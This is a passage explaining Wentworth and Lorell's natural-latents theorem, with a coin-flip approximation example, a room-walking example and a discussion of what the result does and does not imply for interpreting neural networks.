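The main theorem is that Anna can be sure her variable is a function of Ben's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Ben could use the complete state of the first part as his variable, which trivially explains the connection. Anna's variable therefore has to be a function of the first part alone and, by the same argument, of the second part alone. Redundancy is also sufficient, because anything one can learn from each part alone is information the parts share, and Ben's variable contains all the information they share.

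The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. For example, suppose a coin's bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and we flip the coin in two batches of 1,000. Anna records only whether most flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch almost always has the same majority, and seeing all its flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Anna's record. Ben explains both batches by the coin's bias. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Anna's record.

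Wentworth and Lorell also apply the idea to a single system at two times. The walker in the earlier example changes corners often but rarely leaves the room. The current room is approximately a natural latent between the walker's positions ten steps apart, because the walker is still in the same room about 98% of the time and the starting corner has almost no effect on the current one. Separation of scales thus produces a variable that different observers should find.

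This is a possible reason to expect neural networks to have nameable variables. If a person can recognise some property from either half of a text, and a network has a variable that fully explains how the halves are connected, that variable must contain the property. But natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell report no experiment on a trained network. The theory also doesn't identify coarse variables between one layer and the next. A layer's input completely determines its output, so a variable that explains their whole connection has to contain everything in the output.

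The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the observers would still have to work out which words refer to which variables. For a large network, the translation could be as complicated as the non-linear maps that scored perfectly on untrained models, in which case nobody could use it to interpret the network.
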